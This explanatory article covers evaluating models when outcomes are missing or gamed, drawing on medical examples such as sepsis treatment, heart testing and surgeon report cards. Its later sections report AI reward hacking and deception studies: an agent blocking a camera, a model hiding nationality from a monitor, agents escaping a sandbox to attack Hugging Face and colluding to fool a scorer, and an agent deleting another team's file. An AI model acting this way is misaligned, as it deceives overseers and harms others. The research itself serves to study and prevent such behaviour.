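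Under-testing is much harder to establish. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group. If the model's predictions had also held for untested patients, testing the high-risk ones would have found 2,738 more blockages, ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. Doctors had information that the model lacked, such as electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. When the researchers added ECGs for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones.

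They therefore looked at whether a patient died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or got a late diagnosis of heart damage within 30 days, which can be observed in untested patients too. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 8.3% among those whose predicted risk matched the top fifth of tested patients. It was 15.6% for those who matched the top tenth, though that group contained fewer than 100 visits.

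Among high-risk patients who got neither a heart test nor an ECG, 4.3% had an adverse event, still more than twice the threshold. Frailty is unlikely to explain why these patients went untested. If the doctors had recognized the danger but thought the patients too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

### Comparing shifts that test more and less

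Adverse events show that the untested patients were at risk, but not that testing would have helped them. To find out whether it would have, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used a natural experiment, in which something close to chance decides who gets a test or treatment. Staff on some emergency shifts test more often than staff on others, possibly because the nurses who first assess patients differ in what they notice and pass on. The researchers compared patients who arrived on different shifts, adjusting for predicted risk, hour, day of the week and time of year.

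Across all patients, more testing had no statistically significant effect on health. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were 2.6 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third.

The conclusion that more testing would save these patients needs several assumptions:

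- **Similar patients.** Patients on different shifts must be alike in ways that the records don't show. Their recorded characteristics were nearly the same.
- **No other differences in care.** High-testing shifts must not save patients by other means. Low-risk patients didn't benefit from these shifts, which argues against better care in general, but a team more alert to heart problems might also give high-risk patients better drugs or closer monitoring.
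- **Variation in testing.** The comparison says nothing about patients whom even the highest-testing shifts would send home.

The size of the effect is also a reason for caution. In one estimate, 19.9% of high-risk patients on a Monday evening are tested on the highest-testing tenth of shifts and 16.8% on the lowest tenth. Three extra tests per 100 patients could hardly prevent 2.6 deaths. Another estimate, which uses a different statistical model and compares the highest and lowest quarters of shifts, gives rates of 32.3% and 5.8%. At those rates, every ten extra tests would prevent one death, which is more believable but still a very large benefit.

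Mullainathan and Obermeyer estimate that the number of patients who should have been tested but weren't is between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number tested. The lower figure comes from raising the testing rate for the highest-risk fifth of patients to that of the highest-testing shifts. The upper figure comes from applying the cost-effectiveness of testing in tested patients to untested ones, so it relies on some of the same reasoning that produced the implausible 2,738 blockages. Their evidence that doctors missed some high-risk patients is fairly strong, but the number missed is very uncertain.

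### Rewarding a model for patients' survival

Unlike a test, which has one result to discover, a treatment decision has a different possible outcome for each option. The best-known attempt to learn which treatment to give from patients' survival is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give.

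The researchers took records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions and divided each patient's first days of sepsis into four-hour steps. They sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and doses into 25 combinations, five levels of fluid by five of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if the patient died. They then used reinforcement learning to find which doses led to the highest expected reward from each state.

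In records from 128 other hospitals, the researchers estimated an average reward of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, those figures correspond to death rates of about 8% and 22%. Imperial BRC (2018), a research centre involved in the work, announced that the system had matched or beaten the doctor's decision 98% of the time. No patient had received treatment on the system's advice, so all of these figures depended on using the doctors' records to estimate what would have happened under different decisions.

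### Evaluating a policy from other doctors' records

The usual method is importance weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy. A patient's weight, w, multiplies together one ratio for each treatment step:

w = product of [chance that the new policy gives this treatment / chance that doctors give it]

The estimated value of the new policy is then

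V = (1/N) × sum of (w × outcome)

where N is the number of patients. Suppose doctors give 80 of 100 similar patients drug A and 20 of them drug B, and 15 of the 20 survive. The new policy always gives drug B. Patients who got A have a weight of 0, and those who got B have a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. The estimated survival rate is 5 × 15/100 = 75%.

With a single decision, this needs only enough patients who got drug B, but with many decisions, a patient's whole sequence has to match the policy. If doctors agree with the policy 70% of the time at each step, only about 1% of patients will match it through 13 steps. Each of them will have a weight of about 100, so one death can change the result considerably.

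In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's creators, measured how serious this problem is for sepsis. They trained their own policies on a similar set of records. Of the 3,855 patients in the test data, an average of only 25 had received the treatment the learned policy would have chosen at every step. Those patients had stayed in intensive care for an average of 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all test patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched only 167 patients.

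The estimates could also be badly wrong. With one form of importance weighting, the best policy appeared to be never giving fluids or vasopressors. That estimate was based on patients who had received neither, mostly because they weren't very ill. Weighting could correct for this only if enough very ill patients had also gone untreated, and hardly any had.

For the same reason, the learned policies tended to recommend very little treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients usually get aggressive treatment and often die anyway, so the data contained many bad outcomes with treatment and almost none without it.

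Komorowski and colleagues also reported that patients were most likely to survive when the doses they received were closest to the AI Clinician's recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so the pattern can appear whether or not the recommendations are good.

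In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski and colleagues replied to another group of critics that their policy used more vasopressor than the doctors did, so its high score couldn't come from favouring untreated patients. They had also restricted the policy to treatments that doctors chose fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment.

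These are reasonable defences against the charge that the policy was absurd, but they don't show how many patients' treatment matched it over a whole stay. A treatment that 5% of patients receive gives a weight of 20, and two such steps multiply to 400. According to the reply itself, the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

### What have later studies shown?

The AI Clinician's developers later ran it in "shadow mode", showing its recommendations to off-duty doctors, according to Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*. They then planned to run it at the bedside in four intensive care units. The registry entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), describes an observational study of 64 patients, which is too few to detect a plausible effect on deaths.

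A randomized trial has tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. St Emlyn's *To squeeze or not to squeeze* describes the trial, ARISE FLUIDS, which assigned 1,000 patients with septic shock to either restricted fluids and early vasopressors or more fluids and later vasopressors. A specialist wrote on the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal that more patients died in the early-vasopressor group, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The trial didn't test doses tailored to each patient, so it doesn't refute the AI Clinician, but it also doesn't support the large benefit estimated from records.

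A later reinforcement learning study, OVISS, examined when to add a second drug, vasopressin. It favoured starting vasopressin when the dose of the first drug reached about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in practice, according to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. *ABC's of AI*, a guide for clinicians, advises caution because the estimated benefit was larger than earlier trials would suggest. In pooled trials of this type of drug, the risk of death was 0.95 times the usual risk, with a margin of error from 0.87 to 1.04.

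A trial can settle this question more directly. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho will switch in random order between a low and a high threshold for starting vasopressin. The researchers will compare deaths within 28 days under the two thresholds.

### When a prediction changes its own outcome

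A model that only predicts can also affect which outcomes people see. If it gives a patient almost no chance of survival, doctors may withhold treatment, and if the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. This can happen even if no one intends to influence the result.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital decides to treat only those with the longest survival predicted by a model, to spare the others the side effects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

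Suppose there are equal numbers of each type, and radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumours. The survival rates below are invented for illustration. AUC again measures how well the model ranks patients, with ties counting as half:

| | Slow-growing: alive at six months | Fast-growing: alive at six months | Everyone | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 70% | 50% | 60% | 0.60 |
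| After, only slow-growing treated | 70% | 30% | 50% | 0.70 |

Survival falls by 10 points, yet the model can end up with a better score. Its calibration gets worse at first, because it still predicts 50% for patients who now have a 30% chance of survival. But if the hospital retrains it on the new outcomes, it will learn to predict 30%, and its expected Brier score will be 0.21, better than the 0.23 it had when everyone got treatment. A proper scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities under whatever treatment patients receive, so it doesn't penalize a model for making that treatment worse.

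Suppose a model correctly estimates that a patient has a 40% risk of a heart attack, and drugs then reduce that risk to 10%. Training on what happens next teaches the model to predict 10% for similar patients. If doctors then stop prescribing the drugs, the risk returns to 40%.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it only if it leaves treatment unchanged or changes it only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a simple case in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the model divides patients into two groups. A rise in AUC can then mean harm or benefit, depending on which of those two policies the hospital had. Real treatment policies are more varied, so AUC alone is an even less reliable guide to whether the model helps patients.

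Self-fulfilling predictions also create selective labels. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that rules out a form of life support for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival, such as some who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology later improves enough to save these patients, the hospital won't find out, because none of them will receive it. Even a correct prediction can cause this problem. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some patients would have died even with treatment, but once doctors withhold it, nobody can tell which ones.

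### How can researchers recover the missing outcomes?

Randomization is the most reliable way to learn the missing outcomes. In the emergency department example, the hospital could test a random sample of the 780 patients whom doctors would send home. Estimating their 3.2% risk of a blockage to within about one percentage point would take around 1,200 tests, so the hospital would need a larger group of such patients. If the test were catheterization, this would cost tens of millions of dollars and expose more than 1,100 people without a blockage to the risks of the procedure. A bank can randomize more cheaply by approving a few small loans, chosen at random, that it would normally refuse.

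Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023 preprint) recommend evaluating a prediction model by giving it to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others, then comparing how their patients do. This measures the model's effect on health directly, but each new model needs its own trial, and a trial that measures survival takes time. Researchers had published only 86 randomized evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings up to 2024, according to the University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026).

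Natural experiments expose nobody to extra risk, but researchers have to find one, defend its assumptions, and have a lot of data. In the heart study, a shift whose testing rate was one standard deviation higher raised a patient's chance of being tested by only 0.19 percentage points.

Importance weighting needs no new patients. In the emergency department example, if someone had recorded who looked ill, each tested patient who looked ill would count as 200/180 = 1.11 patients, and each tested patient who looked well would count as 800/40 = 20. The estimate would then be (54 × 1.11 + 1 × 20)/1,000 = 8%, which is correct. But a quarter of that estimate comes from the one blockage found among patients who looked well. The estimate would have been 6% with no blockages found in that group and 10% with two.

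The method also fails if nobody recorded patients' appearance, or if doctors never tested anyone who looked well. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second problem is common, because the cases people find easiest to rule out never get a label.

When researchers can't justify a single estimate, they can calculate a range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops methods for this. In the example, if untested patients are no more likely to have a blockage than tested ones, the true rate must be between 5.5% and 25%. That range may be too wide to help decide whom to test.

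The remaining option is to ask experts about cases without outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used experts' ratings of each combination of doses to judge doctors' sepsis treatment choices. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) combines experts' decisions with recorded outcomes. In simulations with selective labels, this method worked better than the alternatives except in its known failure case.

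Expert review is quick and exposes patients to no extra treatment, but it reintroduces the errors of human ratings in cases where there are no outcomes to correct them. In the heart study, doctors hadn't even ordered an ECG for some of the patients who later had heart attacks or died. Experts who judged risk the same way would have labelled those patients healthy.

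## How do people and models game outcome measures?

A complete record of outcomes can still mislead, because a person or a model can often improve the record without doing the job any better. People may do this deliberately, for a bonus or a reputation. A model needs no such motive, since training reinforces whatever raised its reward, including shortcuts that nobody anticipated. There are five main routes:

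| Route | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | A surgeon turns away frail patients, which lowers the surgeon's published death rate |
| Moving losses outside the measured period | A fund sells insurance against a market crash and reports steady profits until the crash comes |
| Influencing the event | A system publishes a forecast that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money |
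| Corrupting the record or the resolver | A simulated robot blocks the camera that watches for its deliveries |
| Harming something that nobody measures | An agent told to free up disk space deletes a file that another team is using |

### A losing strategy with a perfect record

Suppose a trading strategy gains 1 unit a month with a probability of 0.99 and loses 150 units with a probability of 0.01. Its average monthly result is a loss:

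0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51

Someone who sells insurance against a market crash collects premiums every month and almost never pays a claim. If the chance of a loss is 1% each month, the chance of getting through 24 months without one is 0.99^24, or about 79%.

| Length of record | Chance of no losing month | Average total result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | −6 |
| 2 years | 79% | −12 |
| 5 years | 55% | −31 |
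| 10 years | 30% | −61 |

Until its first loss, the strategy gains exactly 1 every month, so its measured standard deviation is zero, although the true one is about 15. A Sharpe ratio or a significance test would therefore make it look better than any sound strategy. After two years, the losing strategy has about a 70% chance of being ahead of a sound one that gains 0.5 a month on average, with a standard deviation of 2.

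More data may not expose the problem, because a crash hits many investments at once. A developer could collect 10,000 monthly results from different shares over the same two calm years and see no losses, whereas 10,000 independent months would contain about 100.

The reward design can also hide the loss permanently. Suppose developers cap the penalty at 50 units so that one terrible month can't dominate an update. The expected reward becomes 0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49, so training will favour the strategy no matter how much data is used. Any cap below 99 units has this effect.

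An expert who read the insurance contracts could see the possible loss on the first day. Developers could also account for the loss within the measured period by deducting from the strategy's results what another firm would charge to take over its open contracts. In this case, an expert's judgement of the strategy is more informative than two years of results.

### Surgeons who turn patients away

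The best-known evidence on how people game outcome measures comes from heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing "report cards" on patients' death rates after coronary bypass surgery. States usually adjust such rates for how ill the patients were, but they can adjust only for what is in the records.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients, each with a recorded risk of 2%. The surgeon can see that ten are frail in a way the records don't show, and their true risk is 10%. The other 90 then have a risk of 1.1%, and the surgeon can expect two deaths. If the surgeon turns the ten frail patients away, expected deaths among those operated on fall to one, while the state's formula predicts 1.8. The surgeon's adjusted death rate drops from 2% to 1.1% with no change in skill. If the frail patients have a 20% risk of dying without the operation, expected deaths among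 all 100 patients rise from two to three.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this effect in national data from 1987 to 1994 on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The data let them compare changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes elsewhere. They studied patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who did not have an operation. A study limited to patients who had surgery would miss any harm to those whom surgeons turned away.

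Dranove and colleagues found that hospitals and surgeons selected their patients, and that patients ended up at hospitals better suited to them. On balance, the report cards led to more spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. The evidence on deaths alone was weaker. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, describes the 0.45-point rise in the two states' average death rate as statistically marginal.

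Surgeons' own answers fit the explanation that public reporting affects which patients they accept. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, cites a survey of New York heart surgeons about two patients with the same risk. One needed a bypass, for which the state published results, and the other needed repair of a torn aorta, for which it didn't. Two-thirds of the surgeons said they would be less likely to operate on the bypass patient. The survey measured only what surgeons said they would do, so we can't use it to estimate how many patients they refused.

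Defenders of publication can reasonably reply that some of the changes helped patients. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* notes that more of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped for difficult cases. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reports that a later study by Chen and Meinecke found improvements in quality as well as patient selection, and concludes that report cards improve care only when the public can see them. Dranove and colleagues limited their verdict to "at least in the short run", and a hospital might need several years to improve its surgery.

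A fall in death rates after hospitals' results become public isn't enough to show that publication caused it, because death rates may be falling everywhere. In one Cleveland study included in the systematic review, mortality fell after publication, but it fell about as fast in the rest of Ohio.

### Making a forecast come true

A proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts, but it also gives the forecaster a reason to change the chance of the event. If an event has a 50% chance, an honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.25. If the forecaster can raise the chance to 90% and forecasts 90%, the expected score improves to 0.09. Lowering the chance to 10% and forecasting 10% gives the same expected score. The score rewards predictability whether the event is good or bad.

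Models could not influence the outcomes they forecast in the experiments that replayed past news, because the events had already happened. A system can influence outcomes when it can publish its forecasts, trade in large amounts or send messages to the people involved. A survival forecast can also affect the outcome when hospitals use it to decide who gets treatment.

Even if a system can't affect an event, it may be able to affect how the event is recorded. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple grid world in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so the agent should earn about 1 point. But the agent can push a box in front of the camera, get one box into the hole undetected and then push in the other. The second point outweighs the penalty for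 up to 99 extra moves, and an agent trained to maximize its total score learned to block the camera.

Language models can exploit a similar weakness without any training on the task. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) adapted older grid worlds for these models in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. In one, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can reach a spot from which all the tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini earned 13.3 points by the visible measure and 3.4 by the hidden measure of tomatoes actually watered. The researchers hadn't told the models the goal, so some of this gap may reflect confusion about the game.

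A more serious case occurred in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. As Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

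### Training on sales, votes and engagement

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when a model learns from commercial or political success. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different personalities, who explained what they thought of each message and chose one. The researchers trained the model to produce the message most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

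These are the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's share of choices rose above 50% when it competed with the untrained model. GPT-4o judged which messages misrepresented a product or contained disinformation:

| Task and model | Gain in share, in points | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
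| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model claimed a watch case was made of silicone, a detail the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. Campaign statements also became more populist, replacing vaguer praise for a candidate who defended the Constitution with attacks on "the radical progressive left."

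The size of the effect varies a lot. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts almost tripled, but the rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches amounted to about three messages in every 1,000. With one message for each of the 1,024 products in the test set, that difference could easily be chance. The paper's headline figures pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods.

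People responded to the trained Llama model much as the simulated customers did. In 925 comparisons of sales pitches, people chose its pitch 56% of the time.

A sale is a realized outcome for the company, but a customer who has read only the pitch chooses with the same kind of information as someone who rates an answer before using it. The reward in *Moloch's Bargain* therefore shares the main weakness of ratings, and its results are closer to those of the shopping chatbots trained on immediate ratings than to those of a forecaster scored on events. Counting a sale only after the customer has kept the product for a month would make the silicone claim riskier. It would do little about a false death toll in a social media post, because readers rarely find out that the number was wrong.

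### MONA's case for judging each step in advance

Farquhar and colleagues argue for replacing outcomes with judgements when an agent takes many steps. In their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), each step earns credit only for its own reward, so the training itself doesn't look ahead. The foresight comes from an overseer, either a person or another model, who judges how useful the step will be later.

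In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step 1 includes everything that follows:

credit = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, and γ sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces the later rewards with the overseer's approval, a₁:

credit = r₁ + a₁

The overseer has to judge the first step, a₁, without seeing what it led to. If an early step sets up a trick that earns reward later, that reward doesn't reinforce the early step. Farquhar and colleagues call such tricks multi-step reward hacking, which needs at least two steps that wouldn't earn the reward separately.

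In one of their environments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, works on programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the expected output. Another language model checks that the tests are valid and correct, but not that they cover the whole problem. Gemini then writes a program, and its reward is based on the share of its own tests that the program passes.

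Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word. The model could write ten correct tests that all use words with two vowels, then write a program that always answers 2. With invented scores and γ equal to 1, the two methods would credit the test-writing step as follows:

| Tests | Score for tests | Score for program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied words | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
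| Ten words with two vowels | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Ordinary training favours the useless tests, but MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards. Ordinary training produced higher measured scores than MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

The environment is partly artificial because the researchers told Gemini to act as a bad programmer who writes incorrect solutions. They did this because Gemini could already solve many of the problems, and they acknowledge that the instruction affects how the model explores and learns.

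### What MONA gives up

A second environment shows the loss in performance. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than is possible without using nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the rewritten applications. The model conveyed nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and raising doubts about the same finances when the applicant was English. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA didn't use nationality and scored about as well as is possible without it.

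Here the lost accuracy came from information that the lender had ruled out, but in other tasks the lost information could be legitimate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would have given that move a low score, so a program trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

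The cheating returned when Farquhar and colleagues let outcomes back into the overseer's judgement. They had a separate, unchanging model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score for the rewritten application. The model in training soon learned to influence that decision through the tone of its summary. The researchers therefore argue against hindsight feedback such as RLHS, in which the rater sees simulated consequences before judging.

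The two studies address different failures. When a chatbot falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, it deceives the user in a single step. MONA can't prevent this if the overseer believes the claim, but hindsight exposes it. MONA was designed for agents that spend several steps preparing to mislead an evaluator.

The most important objection to MONA is that it keeps all of the overseer's mistakes, because later outcomes can't correct them. In reasoning tasks, models that score each step can also be noisy enough to cause severe reward hacking, and rewards for the final answer sometimes work better, according to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

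Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the AI systems of January 2025, which they considered weak enough for developers to detect and correct cheating. They also described a compromise that counts rewards from the next few steps before relying on the overseer. In the camera environment, looking further ahead helped the agent when the overseer's judgement was poor, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

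The conflict largely disappears when the forecast is private. MONA rules out rewards based on the consequences of the model's own actions. The Bank of England's decision isn't a consequence of a forecast that nobody at the bank has seen, so a developer can base the reward on the decision without encouraging the model to influence it.

### How often do current models cheat?

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The company tested 20 models in 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated. These are some of the results in December 2026, with the figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash taken from Faisal's report:

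| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table mean little, since the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

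The tracker measures behaviour in finished models, so it can't show that outcome rewards caused the cheating. Developers combine many kinds of training, and the models differ in other ways too. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards. Çağatan and Zhao did part of this on a small scale by training models with up to 14 billion parameters on the visible scores in their grid worlds. Those scores rose, but performance on the hidden goals didn't improve and sometimes got worse.

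The cheating rate also depends on the task and on how carefully researchers look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity challenges. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37% of their successful attempts involved it, usually by finding a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The models appeared to pass 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An earlier check by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark, though those logs came from other models and may have included failed attempts. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own cheating figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor can miss cases.

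### When is an outcome harder to fake than an opinion?

A rater's opinion depends on the model's output, so the model can raise its score through flattery or a confident tone. Faking an outcome usually requires changing the world or the record, which a model that only submits private forecasts cannot do. This advantage of outcomes over ratings shrinks as a system gains more tools. If an agent can edit files, place large trades or choose its own customers, the outcome may be easier to manipulate than an expert who reviews its work.

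A model trained on outcomes can also still fake whatever those outcomes don't measure. Trade-R1's model trained only on market outcomes couldn't change a share's price by writing persuasively, but it could still make up its reasons for buying the share.

Ratings can fail to reflect outcomes even when nobody is trying to influence the ratings. *Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* compared the online ratings of heart surgeons in five US states with their risk-adjusted death rates. The 590 rated surgeons averaged 4.4 out of 5, and the correlation with death rates was only −0.06, not significantly different from zero. The typical surgeon had four reviews and deaths were rare, so chance would have hidden a modest relationship. Even so, a patient who chose a surgeon by these ratings would have learned almost nothing about the risk of dying. Published death rates are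 more informative about that risk, but surgeons can improve them by refusing patients.

The best way to stop people and models from choosing easy cases is to take away the choice. Developers can assign the questions and score a refusal as a 50% forecast, as Afifi and colleagues did. Hospitals can't force a surgeon to operate, but they can count deaths among all patients who needed surgery, including those who went untreated.

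For forecasts, the resolver should never see the model's output, as in *Future-as-Label*, so that a persuasive argument can't affect the result. It also helps to set the rules and choose the sources before the model answers. The model could still influence the result by editing those sources or publishing articles that the resolver will read, so it should have no write access that would let it do either.

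Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In Kouremetis's experiment, a warning that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight of the 22 models still passed some challenges by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning. Models also moved from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Developers can detect some cheating by planting shortcuts that leave a clear trace. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) added such shortcuts to a set of computer tasks so that a program could identify cheating without a person's or a model's opinion. This method catches only agents that take the planted shortcuts. If developers penalize those shortcuts in training, an agent may learn to avoid them and use others, so some checks should stay out of the reward. In the programming experiment, the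 separate tests exposed the useless programs because the model had never trained on those tests.

When agents work in teams, catching a cheat may come too late to stop teammates from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. The rate was 94% among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat reduced copying, but 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned down a teammate's cheat. A developer who finds a cheat in a shared record should therefore delete it rather than label it "rejected", because other agents can still see how a labeled cheat works.

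## How can ratings and outcomes be combined while outcomes are pending?

When outcomes take five years to arrive, a developer has to train on something else in the meantime. The shopping study had a language model simulate the outcome, and Trade-R1 had a judge check the reasoning behind each return. Developers can also train on signals they can already observe, such as an early measurement or a market price, or use the few outcomes that have arrived to correct the ratings of cases that are still pending.

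### Early measurements that stand in for the outcome

A surrogate is an early measurement used in place of an outcome that hasn't arrived yet. Cancer researchers measure whether a drug shrinks tumours, for example, because survival takes much longer to observe.

A surrogate can predict the outcome well and still be dangerous as a target. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave them drugs to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled only patients in whom the drugs had improved the surrogate by suppressing the extra beats, then gave some of them a drug and the others a placebo. Over an average of ten months, encainide and flecainide more than doubled the death rate (63 of 755 patients died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo), according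 to NEJM Journal Watch (1991).

A model rewarded for suppressing extra heartbeats would have learned to prescribe these drugs. More data on heartbeats wouldn't have helped, because the drugs did suppress the extra beats.

The trial found that the drugs harmed heart attack survivors, which doesn't show that they harm everyone. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors were wrong to extend the result to people with other heart conditions. Whether a surrogate works can depend on the patients as well as the treatment.

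The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a test for surrogates in 1989. Under the Prentice criterion, once we know the surrogate, knowing which treatment a patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome:

P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

If extra heartbeats met this criterion, two patients with the same number of them would have the same chance of dying, whether or not one of them took a drug. In CAST, the chances differed, so the drugs must have affected survival in some way that the count of extra beats didn't reflect.

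### Combining several surrogates into one prediction

A single early measurement rarely captures everything a treatment does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several into a prediction of the final outcome. They need two sets of data. The first comes from an experiment that has recorded treatments and early measurements but not the final outcome. The second is an older set with early measurements and final outcomes, and it needn't include the treatment. The method then has three steps:

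1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements and from people's characteristics before treatment. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
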